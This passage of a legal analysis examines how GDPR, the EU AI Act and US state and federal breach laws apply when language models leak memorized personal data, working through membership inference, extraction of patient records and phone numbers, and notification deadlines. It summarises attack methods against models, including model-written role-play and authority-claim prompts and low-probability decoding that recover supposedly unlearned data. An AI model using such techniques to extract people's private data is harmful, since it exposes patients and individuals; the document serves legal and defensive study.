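The GDPR defines personal data as "any information" about an identified or identifiable person. "This man was probably a patient at the HIV clinic" is information about a man whose name the tester already knows. In *Breyer*, the Court applied the requirement that identification be reasonably likely. That requirement concerns whether someone can work out who the person is, and it sets no minimum probability that a statement about a known person is true.

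A statement about a person can be personal data even if it is incorrect. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would make no sense if inaccurate data fell outside the definition. The EDPB's opinion on AI models refers to personal data that are "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)". In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a case about medicines ordered online, the EU Court treated customers' orders as health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. A tester's note that someone is probably an HIV patient is therefore likely to be health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data.

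ICLE focuses on verbatim reproduction because it considers this most relevant to whether a model functions as a store of personal data. That focus is reasonable for studying storage, but it would be too narrow as a definition of personal data because it would exclude inferences like the tester's.

### When the clinic has disclosed it

The tester's conclusion can be personal data even if the clinic disclosed none. But if the attack is reliable, the clinic's argument that the tester only inferred who was a patient is weak. Suppose a dating site's login page gives one error message for a wrong password and another for an unknown email address. Anyone can use the difference to check whether an email address has an account, though the site never displays a list of members. A reliable membership inference attack gets the same kind of yes-or-no answer from the clinic's model.

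Accuracy matters more for disclosure than for the definition of personal data. If the person was a patient, the tester has learned a fact that the clinic should have kept confidential. If the result is a false positive, the clinic has no record of the person and so has disclosed nothing about them. The tester still holds a false and potentially very harmful statement about that person, which is personal data in the tester's hands.

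A correct result may also be too weak to count as a disclosure. If it raises the probability that someone has a diagnosis from 50% to 99%, the tester has come close to learning the diagnosis. But if the probability rises only from 0.1% to 9%, the tester would probably be wrong to conclude that any one person has it, though publishing the list of names could still do harm. The law sets no threshold, and a court would probably have to consider how much the attack added to what the tester already knew.

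An attacker may already have the record being tested, since attacks on clinical models often start from a patient's note, as *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* points out. Someone with a letter from an HIV clinic already knows that the person is a patient there, so the attack reveals only whether the clinic used the letter to train the model. The danger is greater when the attacker can get the same details from another source. An insurer, for example, might have a customer's age, blood results and prescriptions but not the name of the clinic. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that membership can reveal where someone received care, and that attacks would be far more worrying if they worked with much less information about the person.

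Membership in a web crawl usually reveals little. If a tester shows that a chatbot was trained on a professor's university page, this means only that a developer copied a page anyone could read. That may support a complaint about unlawful training, but it reveals nothing private about the professor. A model fine-tuned only on a forum for recovering alcoholics would be closer to one trained on a clinic's records, even if the forum was public, because a tester who linked a post to its author would learn something sensitive about that person from the post's presence in the training data.

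### The objection that every statistic reveals something

If a clinic reports that most of its patients are men over 40, readers can revise their guesses about whether any man over 40 in town is a patient. A rule that treated every such revision as a disclosure would stop clinics from publishing statistics.

Geneticists faced this problem before language models existed. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that a person's DNA could be detected in a mixture even when it made up less than 0.1% of the total. The same idea worked on published averages from genetic studies. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, then closed public access to these averages for studies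 they had funded. In 2019, the NIH relaxed its policy for most studies but not sensitive ones. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* explains that the practical risk had seemed low because an attacker needed the person's genome, but it presents a method that doesn't need one.

Differential privacy answers the objection more precisely. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part in the study. The insurer has inferred something about him, but not from his record. Differential privacy allows this kind of inference and limits only how much his own record can change the study's results. This distinction would help a court decide whether the clinic had disclosed a patient's data or merely published a useful model.

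Differential privacy guarantees that one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. This includes a positive result from a membership inference attack, so the attack's true positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false positive rate. The attack in the table has a ratio of 100, which is possible only if ε is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. With ε = 1, a positive result could raise a 0.1% probability that a record was in the training data to at most about 0.27%. The versions of differential privacy that developers use for neural networks usually add a small allowance, δ, to this limit.

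Jebreel and Sánchez regard differential privacy with ε of 1 or less as meaningful protection, but note that its drawbacks have discouraged developers from using it. In their tests, ordinary measures against overfitting cut the LiRA attack's true positive rate about sixfold on average, but these measures don't guarantee protection for any individual patient. Even at ε = 1, an employer who already thought it 50% likely that an employee was a patient of the clinic could become 73% sure.

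## When the duty to notify begins and whom it binds

After a personal data breach, the controller must decide whether to tell a regulator, the people whose data was exposed, or neither. The 72-hour limit for telling the regulator starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which may be months after the model first disclosed the data. The controller will often learn of it from the researcher who attacked the model.

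### When a controller becomes aware

In the EDPB's view, a controller is aware of a breach once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. An unconfirmed report doesn't start the 72-hour notification period. After a tip from an individual, a news outlet or another source, the controller may investigate briefly to find out whether a breach has occurred. This initial investigation must begin as soon as possible and should take long only in exceptional cases. A developer that ignores a researcher's email for a month can't claim it was unaware. If the report was correct, the regulator may treat the delay as a failure to notify.

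How long the investigation can reasonably take depends on the evidence. A model's output is often less conclusive than a misdirected letter, because the model may have guessed a phone number or found it through a web search. A hospital can check a suspicious output against its own clinical notes within minutes, while the developer of a web-trained model may have to search terabytes of text. But the law requires only reasonable certainty, which is less than a researcher needs to prove memorization. If the output gives a private individual's full name with the correct number and address, and web search was off, the developer should probably treat the output as sufficient evidence.

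A developer should investigate at once if a paper names its model and describes records extracted from it, even if the researchers never contacted the developer. A general finding that language models leak personal data doesn't make every developer aware of a breach.

### From a researcher's email to the deadline

For counting the hours, the EDPB refers to Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general rules on time limits. Under these rules weekends count, but the hour in which the controller becomes aware does not. Suppose a researcher reports the leak of the patient's record, the second test case, in November 2026:

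1. Monday 9 November, 16:20: The researcher emails the hospital's security team. The email gives the prompt and says that the output looks like a real patient's record, but leaves the record out.
2. Tuesday 10 November, 09:30: The team reads the email and starts to investigate.
3. Wednesday 11 November, 11:40: The team runs the prompt, gets part of a record and finds the same text in a real patient's notes. The hospital is now aware.
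4. Wednesday 11 November, 12:00: The 72 hours begin.
5. Saturday 14 November, 12:00: The 72 hours end.

If the email had contained the full output, with the patient's name and hospital number, the hospital would have had clear evidence as soon as somebody read it. If somebody had read it before 17:00 on Monday, the deadline would have been 17:00 on Thursday. A researcher may still have good reason not to email a patient's record.

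Regulation 1182/71 requires any period of two days or more to include at least two working days. A controller that becomes aware on a Friday afternoon might therefore have slightly longer to notify, but it would be unwise to rely on this. The controller must still notify without undue delay, so the time limit is a maximum. A researcher's promise to hold back publication for some weeks doesn't pause the time limit.

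By Saturday the hospital probably won't know how many other patients' records the model can reproduce. Its notice must describe the breach, the likely consequences and the hospital's response, and give a contact point, but the number of people affected can be approximate. The hospital can send missing details in stages. If further tests extract more records in the same way over a short period, the hospital may be able to report them together. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

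### The two risk thresholds

The controller must notify the regulator of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also notify those people if a high risk is likely. The EDPB lists factors for assessing the risk, such as the sensitivity of the data, how easily someone can identify the person, how many people the breach affects, and how severe and lasting the harm could be. A breach can be serious enough even if it affects only one person. When a breach involves health data, the controller should assume that harm is likely.

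Context can make ordinary data dangerous. Disclosing a name and address is usually harmless, but the consequences could be severe if it leads a birth parent to a child's adoptive family. The developer of a model trained on web data usually knows nothing about the person whose phone number leaked, who may be hiding from a violent former partner. The EDPB advises controllers to notify when they are in doubt.

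If the disclosure in each test case is a breach, the likely results are:

| Case | Tell the regulator? | Tell the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's email address, still public | Probably not | No |
| Patient's record | Yes | Yes |
| HIV clinic, reliable attack | Yes | Yes |
| Private phone number | Probably | Only if a high risk is likely |

The message to the patient must explain in plain language what happened, what may follow and what the hospital is doing about it. The hospital should send it separately from newsletters and other routine messages. A press release or a post on its blog would not be enough alone.

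Article 34 has three exceptions to the duty to tell people. The first covers data that the controller had already made unintelligible to outsiders, for example by encryption. It rarely applies to a model's parameters because, although they look unintelligible, anyone who can run the model can turn them into readable text. The second applies if the controller has since removed the high risk, and the third if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort.

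The controller must record the facts, effects and remedy of every breach, including those it doesn't report. For a leak from a model, a useful record would include the model version, the prompt, the randomness settings and the number of attempts, because the same prompt may give a different answer later. The record should contain as little of the extracted text as possible, since every copy must also be protected.

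### Whether a researcher is a trusted recipient

A controller may not have to notify anyone if the data reached only a recipient it can trust. The EDPB's examples are the wrong department of the same organisation and a supplier the controller often uses. The controller has an "ongoing relationship" with such a recipient and knows something about its history and procedures, so it can reasonably expect the recipient to return or destroy the data. This may remove the risk to the person, but the breach has still happened and the controller must record it.

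An independent researcher whom the developer has never dealt with doesn't fit this description, even if they mean well, because the developer can't know how they store the data or who else has seen it. Someone who has reported flaws to the same developer for years comes much closer. The assessment depends on the individual case, so a stranger could also lower the risk by confirming in writing that they extracted one record, showed it to nobody and deleted it.

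The researcher's reliability is only one factor, however. A misdirected letter has one recipient, but a model can give the same record to anyone who sends the right prompt, so the hospital also has to find out whether anybody else obtained the record. If complete logs show that nobody did, the researcher's reliability may determine whether the hospital must notify. Without logs, the researcher's reliability matters much less.

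### When one company builds the model and another deploys it

The controller must notify the regulator. A processor must tell its controller about a breach without undue delay, and doesn't assess the risk first. The EDPB considers the controller aware, in principle, once the processor has told it. If the researcher had written to the software firm that fine-tuned the hospital's model, the hospital's 72 hours would normally begin when the firm told the hospital. A firm that waited two weeks to do so would have broken its own duty. If the same incident affected twelve hospitals, the firm would have to tell all twelve. Its contract may allow it to notify the regulator on a hospital's behalf, but the hospital remains legally responsible.

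The division of duties is less clear if neither company works on the other's behalf. Suppose a travel agency builds a chatbot on a developer's commercial model, and the chatbot gives a customer a plumber's phone number that the model memorized from the web. The developer chose the training data, so it is the more obvious controller for the leaked number. But the agency chose to offer the model to its customers, so it may be a controller for the chatbot's answers. The developer may also be the agency's processor for the customers' messages. Then, if a fault showed one customer's messages to another, the agency would have the duty to notify.

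Companies that jointly decide why and how to process the data must agree on their respective duties. The EDPB recommends that their contract name the one responsible for breach notices. Separate controllers have no such obligation. Article 33 requires a processor to warn its controller but doesn't require one controller to warn another. The agency could find the leak, block the number in its own chatbot and never tell the developer, whose other customers would remain exposed. A contract can require the two to warn each other and share evidence, since the agency's logs show who received the number and the developer's training set may show where it came from.

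If a breach affects several countries, a developer outside the EU normally notifies one lead authority if it has an establishment in the EU. If it has only a legal representative there, it must notify the regulator in every European Economic Area country where affected people live, which could mean up to 30 countries for a model trained on the web.

#### When the weights are public

If publishing an open-weight model was itself the breach, the developer that published it is the controller most likely to have a duty to notify. The developer can tell the regulator, take down the download page and issue a warning, but it can't see who has run the model or recall the copies. A company that offers a downloaded copy as a service has logs of its own users' queries, but usually no access to the original training data.

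The GDPR doesn't apply to individuals who run a model at home for purely personal purposes. Testing that uses other people's data and is meant for publication is unlikely to qualify for this exemption. But even if the GDPR applies to a tester who extracts a private phone number, Article 33 doesn't require the tester to report the developer's breach, so the developer may never become aware of it.

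### When the controller doesn't know whose data can come out

A researcher may extract a phone number with no name attached. The developer can call the number, but it may have a new owner, and the call could reveal something to the wrong person. If a controller lacks the information to contact someone, the EDPB expects it to inform that person once it can, for example when they request access to their data and supply the missing details.

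If finding and contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller must use a public announcement or something similar that informs people equally well. It could also set up a page where people can check whether the breach affects them. If anyone could enter any phone number, though, the page would reveal whether that number was in the model's training data, which is what a membership inference attack is meant to find out. The developer would first have to check that the visitor controls the number.

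The developer can estimate the scale by attacking its own model. Suppose a search of its training set finds two million phone numbers, and tests on a random sample of 10,000 extract 20 of them. That is 0.2%, so the model probably contains about 4,000 extractable numbers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2,400 to 6,200. A stronger attack or more queries would give a higher figure.

For a hosted chatbot, those 4,000 numbers are not all part of a breach, because most may never have reached a user. If the developer has kept logs, it can search them for the numbers. An open-weight model has no central log, and its release may have disclosed every number that someone could realistically extract.

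### How far filters and unlearning can close a leak

Taking a chatbot offline stops it from disclosing anything more. A controller that wants to keep it running will usually start with a filter. A developer can block a particular phone number within hours, but a filter that looks for the digits may miss the same number written out in words.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods which change only the prompt or the choice of output tokens leave the information in the model's parameters. The book experiments showed that persistent users can also get past filters, so filters are most useful against accidental disclosure on a service that the controller hosts.

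Machine unlearning goes further by trying to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. In one common approach, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, while using a sample of other text to preserve its general abilities.

#### The Microsoft and UMass study

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested whether information stays forgotten when someone tries to get it back. They taught a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, about 200 invented authors, then used unlearning to remove the information about two of them, which was covered by 40 questions and answers.

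Three of the four methods they attacked worked very well by the standard measure, forget quality, which compares the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model that never saw the two authors. A score of 1 is best. These three scored at least 0.919, and the fourth scored 0.765.

The researchers then had a second model write attack prompts and revise them when they failed. These prompts included role assignments, claims of authority and sentences to complete. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time against the four unlearning methods, compared with 87.5% against the model without unlearning, so by this measure unlearning had achieved very little.

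Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (30 November 2026) concludes that a model can appear to have forgotten information that can still be recovered from it. That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. A person who checked ten of the responses agreed with the automated judge on only seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak.

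Another problem is that the model may be guessing. In the study's main example, it correctly says that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from the name. The success rates would be more informative if Gupta and colleagues compared them with those of a model never trained on information about the authors, rather than with the rate for the model before unlearning.

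#### What other tests found

The experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to the case of the private phone number because it used random details that are much harder to guess. They trained a model on invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers for 400 fictitious people, then applied unlearning to some of them. After one unlearning method, the model answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then restricted its output to letters and digits and picked the least likely character at each step. This recovered up to 97% of the postcodes, because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

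This attack requires access to the model's internal scores. Ordinary chatbot users don't have that access, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. Unlearning also doesn't remove the data from copies people have already downloaded.

Facts about people can be harder to remove from a model than numbers. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can often infer a forgotten fact from related facts it retains. For example, a model that has forgotten a patient's HIV diagnosis might infer it from the patient's prescriptions, whereas one person's phone number can't be calculated from another's. Wang and colleagues made the forgetting more thorough by also removing some of the supporting facts.

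*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that translating the test questions could also change whether a model was judged to have forgotten something. Gupta and colleagues found much less leakage when they simply translated their questions, with 33 leaks in 1,116 answers, although the rate in German was 10%. The two studies used different unlearning methods, and both tested invented facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning. Real data from a model's original training may behave differently.

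Newer methods do better. *Cascade* (2026) reports some recoverable text, but less than the other practical methods in its comparison. It also warns against counting only exact matches, because one older method allowed no successful attacks by that standard but still produced text that partly overlapped with the original. Partial recovery can still cause harm. For example, someone who has eight digits of a ten-digit phone number, and knows which two are missing, has only 100 possibilities to try.

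A good score on a forgetting test is therefore weak evidence that a controller has removed a high risk, which the second exception in Article 34 requires. The controller should at least repeat the researcher's attack, with variations and a realistic number of attempts. The hospital can remove the risk more reliably by withdrawing its model and fine-tuning the original one again without identifiable notes. To do the same, the developer of a large web-trained model would have to repeat a far more expensive training run.

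Telling people about a leak that is still open could attract attackers. Under the GDPR's preamble, a controller may have more time to inform people while it acts to prevent further breaches, but the deadline for telling the regulator stays the same.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify a regulator of a breach, and would require notice only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the security company Bright Defense, reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported both changes in February 2026, saying they would reduce administrative work without weakening protection.

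The higher threshold would matter more than the extra day. The hospital would still have to report the leak of the patient's record, but the developer whose model disclosed a private phone number often would not, unless the disclosure put the number's owner in particular danger or the leak affected many people. Regulators would hear less about the kind of contact details that researchers have repeatedly extracted. Controllers would still have to recognise the exceptional cases in which disclosing a phone number is dangerous, often without knowing anything about its owner.

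The Commission also wants organisations to file reports under several laws through one platform, which the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would set up and test first (LexBlog, 2025). The European Parliament's summary calls this principle "report once, share many". Currently, a hospital whose model was stolen in a network break-in might have to report the theft under both the GDPR and NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. According to Bright Defense, reporting through the platform would become compulsory 18 months after the new law enters into force, or 24 months if the platform isn't ready. The deadlines in the other laws would not change.

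#### The disputed definition of personal data

Under the Commission's most contested proposed change, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), a working paper from March, includes the proposed explanation that if the organisation passed the information to someone who could identify the person, the information would become personal data only for the recipient.

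This could affect who has to report a leak. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes a model on notes in which a hospital has replaced the names with codes, and the firm's chatbot shows one of the notes to the patient's neighbour, who recognises the patient from the details. The firm could argue that the note was never personal data in its hands, so it had no breach to report. The hospital couldn't make that argument because it can link the codes to names, and neither could a developer whose own model readily produces full names and addresses.

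Germany argued in its comments on the working paper that the definition itself should include the EU Court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*. The data protection authorities objected, and White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

The member states agreed with the authorities and kept the existing definition. Their negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), also adds rules on pseudonymisation and replaces the single EU platform with entry points in each country.

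Another part of the working paper would let developers keep memorized sensitive data, such as health information, that remain in a model unintentionally, if removing them would require disproportionate effort. The developer would then have to protect those data effectively from disclosure and from use in the model's outputs. Given the results on filters and unlearning, effective protection could be hard to demonstrate for a public chatbot and even harder for an open-weight model.

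#### Where the proposal stands

The Digital Omnibus was still a proposal in early December 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the member states' position, the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that EU leaders called in March for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, but this one will almost certainly miss that date. The current rules still apply, and the proposal would not change UK law.

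### Whether a leak is also a serious incident under the AI Act

The EU AI Act has a separate reporting duty for serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these by their results, which include death, serious harm to someone's health, and the infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak that infringes the GDPR could qualify. A leak that happened despite appropriate security might be a personal data breach but infringe no obligation, in which case it would fall outside this part of the definition. It could still qualify if someone were killed or seriously hurt as a result, for example by a violent former partner who used a leaked address to find them.

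The duty under Article 73 covers only high-risk AI systems. The provider of such a system must report a serious incident to the national authority that supervises these products, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A bank's model for assessing loan applicants would normally be high-risk. The hospital's tool for drafting summaries might not be, unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification. A separate omnibus law on AI, which took effect in July 2026, has postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, so this reporting duty may have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

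Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, already have a similar duty under Article 55. They must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, even if the model is open-weight. The developer in the phone number case would have to consider this duty only if its model were in this class, and a single leaked number would probably not be serious enough to report. A report to the AI Office would not replace a notice to the data protection regulator, whose 72-hour limit would usually expire first.

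## How United States breach laws treat extracted data

If a chatbot gives a stranger the phone number of a private individual in California, its developer normally has no duty to notify anyone. In the EU, the developer would probably have to report the same leak to a regulator. The United States has no general breach law like the GDPR's. Each state has its own statute, which covers only listed kinds of data, mostly those useful for fraud. Federal rules add duties for hospitals, insurers and health apps.

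### What a state statute covers

State laws usually define a breach as the unauthorized acquisition of computerized data that compromises the security or confidentiality of personal information. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces California's statute, which defines it similarly. The definition doesn't require anyone to bypass a safeguard, so a model's leak of personal data in response to an ordinary question could qualify. New York and Florida also count unauthorized access, even if the person doesn't copy the data.

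The definition of personal information is much narrower than the GDPR's. In California, the data must include a person's last name and first name or initial, together with at least one of these:

- a Social Security, driver's licence, passport or similar government number
- a bank account or card number, with any code needed to use it
- medical or health insurance information
- genetic data, or biometric data used to verify identity
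- data from an automated licence plate reader

A username or email address also counts, but only with a password or security answer that opens the account.

This list leaves out most of the personal data that researchers have extracted from models. Even the GPT-2 output with one person's full contact details would not require notice in California, though output with a name and a Social Security number would. The business must notify people if it reasonably believes that an unauthorized person acquired their data, so it would first have to check that the model hadn't made up the number.

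The listed types of data also count only when they appear with the person's name. If a hospital's model outputs a diagnosis and an admission date without the patient's name, the leak falls outside the California statute, even if a neighbour would recognise the patient from those details.

#### Public information

California's notification law excludes information lawfully made available to the public from government records. A Social Security number in a published court file is therefore exempt, even if a chatbot makes it much easier to find.

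Other public information is not automatically exempt. Suppose a man describes his cancer treatment on a public forum under his real name, and a chatbot repeats the details. The output combines a name with medical information, and a forum post is not a government record. The developer could still argue that repeating a public post doesn't compromise its confidentiality. Colorado's exclusion also covers widely distributed media, so it would exempt the same details if they came from a newspaper interview.

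#### Good-faith acquisition

Under the California statute, there is no breach if an employee or agent of the business acquires the data in good faith for the business's purposes, provided nobody then misuses the data or discloses it without authority. Colorado, Florida and New York also limit their exceptions to employees and agents.

A security firm hired to attack a model can usually rely on this exception, but an independent researcher can't, even if they report the leak within the hour and delete the data. A public invitation to test the model wouldn't necessarily make the researcher the company's agent. Anti-hacking law has a separate test for authorization.

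A researcher's good conduct may still matter in states that consider the risk of harm. In Florida, a company can avoid notifying people if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that identity theft or other financial harm is unlikely. California's notification statute has no such exception. If an outside researcher extracts one Californian's name and Social Security number, the company may have to notify that person even if it is sure the researcher deleted both.

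### California's 30-day deadline

Since 1 January 2026, California has required businesses to notify affected people within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach or being notified of it (Data Protection Report, *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement*, 2025). The state previously required notice without unreasonable delay but set no fixed number of days. Mondaq lists New York, Colorado and Florida as other states with 30-day limits.

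A business may take longer to notify victims if law enforcement needs the delay, or if the business needs time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its system. A developer might need months to find out how many Social Security numbers its model can reproduce. But if it has already identified one victim, it would struggle to justify making that person wait until the investigation ends.

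If the business has to notify more than 500 Californians, it must also send the state's attorney general a sample notice within 15 days of notifying them. The attorney general may therefore not learn of a large leak until 45 days after its discovery, whereas in the EU the business normally notifies the regulator before the people affected. This California statute doesn't require the business to report smaller leaks to the attorney general.

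A company that holds data for someone else must tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach, and the owner then has 30 days to notify the people affected. A developer that trained on web text may not know how to reach them. If so, California lets it give substitute notice by emailing those whose email addresses it has, posting a notice on its website for at least 30 days, and informing major statewide media. A business can also give substitute notice if individual notice would cost more than $250,000 or more than 500,000 people are affected.

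The statute applies to a business that owns or licenses "computerized data that includes personal information". A developer could argue that it owns a set of parameters, not the Social Security numbers that someone extracted from them. No court appears to have ruled on this argument, but California lawmakers considered a similar one in 2024.

### AB 1008 and personal information in AI systems

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people rights such as seeing, correcting and deleting the personal information that businesses hold about them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) added that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information". Because this wording refers to what a system can do, the system can contain personal information before anyone extracts it.

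An earlier draft was more explicit and listed the "model weights of artificial neural networks", meaning a model's parameters, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024). Industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, and that businesses might be unable to handle deletion requests for them. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to compressed files. She argued that a business could otherwise put customers' information into a model, sell the model and escape the privacy law that would apply to a compressed spreadsheet.

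That comparison is convincing for a model built to reproduce a customer list, but less so for one that retains a few phone numbers from trillions of words. Bauer-Kahan agreed to replace "model weights" with the current wording. She also dropped a clause that would have stopped scraped web data from counting as publicly available.

The change left it unclear how far the law covers a model on its own. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the law doesn't define "systems", a term that could include the filters and interface around a model. A legislative analysis suggested that a business could comply with a deletion request by filtering the system's outputs, which would leave the information in the parameters. Francis and colleagues conclude that the law does not necessarily treat models themselves as containing personal information.

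The state's privacy regulator took a firmer position on AI systems. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, told the agency's board that personal information in an AI system is still personal information, and that the bill only restated existing law. Her memo did not analyse the model and its filters separately.

AB 1008 does not expand the duty to notify people of a breach, because it amended only the CCPA's definitions and the notification statute has its own. In Mahoney's main example, researchers had supplied ChatGPT with the names and email addresses of *New York Times* reporters, and later queries could retrieve them. An email address can be personal information under the CCPA, but leaking it without a password does not require a breach notice.

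The amendment could still influence a court deciding whether a model is "computerized data that includes personal information". It would be odd to hold that an AI system contains a person's Social Security number when that person asks for the number to be deleted, but not when a stranger extracts it.

### When people can sue

The CCPA also lets people sue over some breaches. According to FindLaw, the business must have failed to maintain reasonable security, and this failure must have led to unauthorized access and "exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" of unencrypted data. The data must again be on a closed list, which comes from a third California statute that AB 1008 did not amend.

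A successful plaintiff gets between $100 and $750 per incident, or actual damages if these are higher. The state adjusts the $100 and $750 limits for inflation. If a model leaked the Social Security numbers of 4,000 named people, the total before adjustment would be $400,000 to $3 million, and those people would not have to prove financial loss.

This right is narrower than the duty to notify because it requires a security failure. A developer that fine-tuned a public chatbot on unfiltered tax records and never tested it for leaks would have a weak defence. A developer that tested carefully but lost data to an entirely new attack might have to notify people without owing them damages.

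Before suing for these fixed damages, people must give the business 30 days' written notice of the alleged violation. If the business actually cures the violation and confirms this in writing, people can't sue for fixed damages. But adding reasonable security after a breach doesn't cure it, so a developer probably couldn't avoid a claim by adding a filter after someone had extracted the numbers.

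The CCPA covers only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds for size or data use, and it exempts medical information regulated by California's medical privacy law or by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Patients can instead sue under the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which lets them recover $1,000 for a negligent release without proving actual harm. In a 2014 case about a stolen Sutter Health computer that held the records of about four million patients, a California appeal court required evidence that someone had viewed the records. An extraction can provide that evidence, because the tester has usually read the output.

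### Patient records and HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and health-care providers that carry out transactions such as insurance billing electronically. It also applies to their business associates, the companies that handle patient information for them. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a hospital's notes would normally be a business associate. The developer of a general chatbot would not be one, even if its web training data included someone's medical file.

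If someone acquires or discloses patient information in a way HIPAA doesn't permit, the law presumes a breach. The hospital can rebut this by demonstrating a low probability that the information has been compromised. It must consider at least four factors:

1. the nature and extent of the information, including how easily it could identify the patient
2. who used or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
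4. how far the hospital has reduced the risk

If an independent researcher extracts a named patient's diagnosis, the first and third factors favour notice. The second factor concerns the recipient. Under guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), disclosure is less risky if the recipient has its own duty to protect privacy, as another hospital would. The researcher usually has no such duty, but a reliable written promise to destroy the record would help the hospital under the fourth factor. The hospital would also need to show that nobody else had obtained the record with the same prompt.

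HIPAA also has a good-faith exception, but it covers only the organisation's workforce and people acting under its authority. Another exception covers information that the recipient could not reasonably have retained, so it does not apply if the researcher has saved the output on a laptop.

The hospital must tell the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. HHS counts the 60 days from when the organisation first knows of the incident, even if it hasn't yet confirmed that it is a breach. In the earlier example, the European hospital became aware on Wednesday 11 November, after matching the output to a patient's notes. An American hospital's 60 days would probably begin on Tuesday 10 November, when its team read the researcher's email, and end on 9 January 2027.

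For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, the hospital can wait until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to tell HHS. For a larger breach, it must notify HHS at the same time as it notifies the patients. California gives its licensed hospitals and clinics only 15 business days to inform both the patient and the state health department.

Membership inference is harder to classify. The fact that a named person is a patient at an HIV clinic is protected health information. But the presumption of breach applies only after an impermissible use or disclosure, and the clinic could argue that its model gave out only a score, not patient information. If that argument failed, the clinic could still try to show a low probability of compromise, which would be difficult if the attack was reliable and easier if it was weak.

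### Health apps and the Federal Trade Commission

Many health apps fall outside HIPAA because their makers aren't health care providers or insurers and don't work on behalf of one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies that offer personal health records. Since it was amended in 2024, the rule clearly covers many apps that can combine health information from more than one source, such as a migraine diary that accepts users' notes and smartwatch data.

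Under its Health Breach Notification Rule, the FTC counts any acquisition of identifiable health information without the user's authorization as a breach, including a deliberate disclosure by the company. In the first case under the rule, in 2023, the drug discount service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of failing to notify users that it had shared their health information with companies such as Facebook and Google. Under the better reading of the GDPR, such deliberate sharing would be an infringement but not a breach.

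Suppose the maker of the migraine diary fine-tunes a chatbot on users' entries, and the chatbot shows one woman's entry, with her name, to another user. The company would probably have to notify her within 60 days. If the leak affected 500 or more people, the company would have to tell the FTC at the same time. A general chatbot trained on web text is not a health record, so the rule wouldn't apply merely because the chatbot had memorized a diagnosis.

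### ICLE's argument about disclosure and parameters

In its February 2026 brief, ICLE argues that US privacy law regulates what particular organisations do with identifiable information, not what a model's parameters might contain. The five federal statutes it examines, including HIPAA and the main laws on credit reports and children's online data, each apply to defined organisations. None expressly treats a model's parameters as a record about a person. ICLE concludes that memorized data in a model do not create liability by themselves. Liability can arise when an output unlawfully discloses someone's information, or when a regulated organisation fails to protect it.

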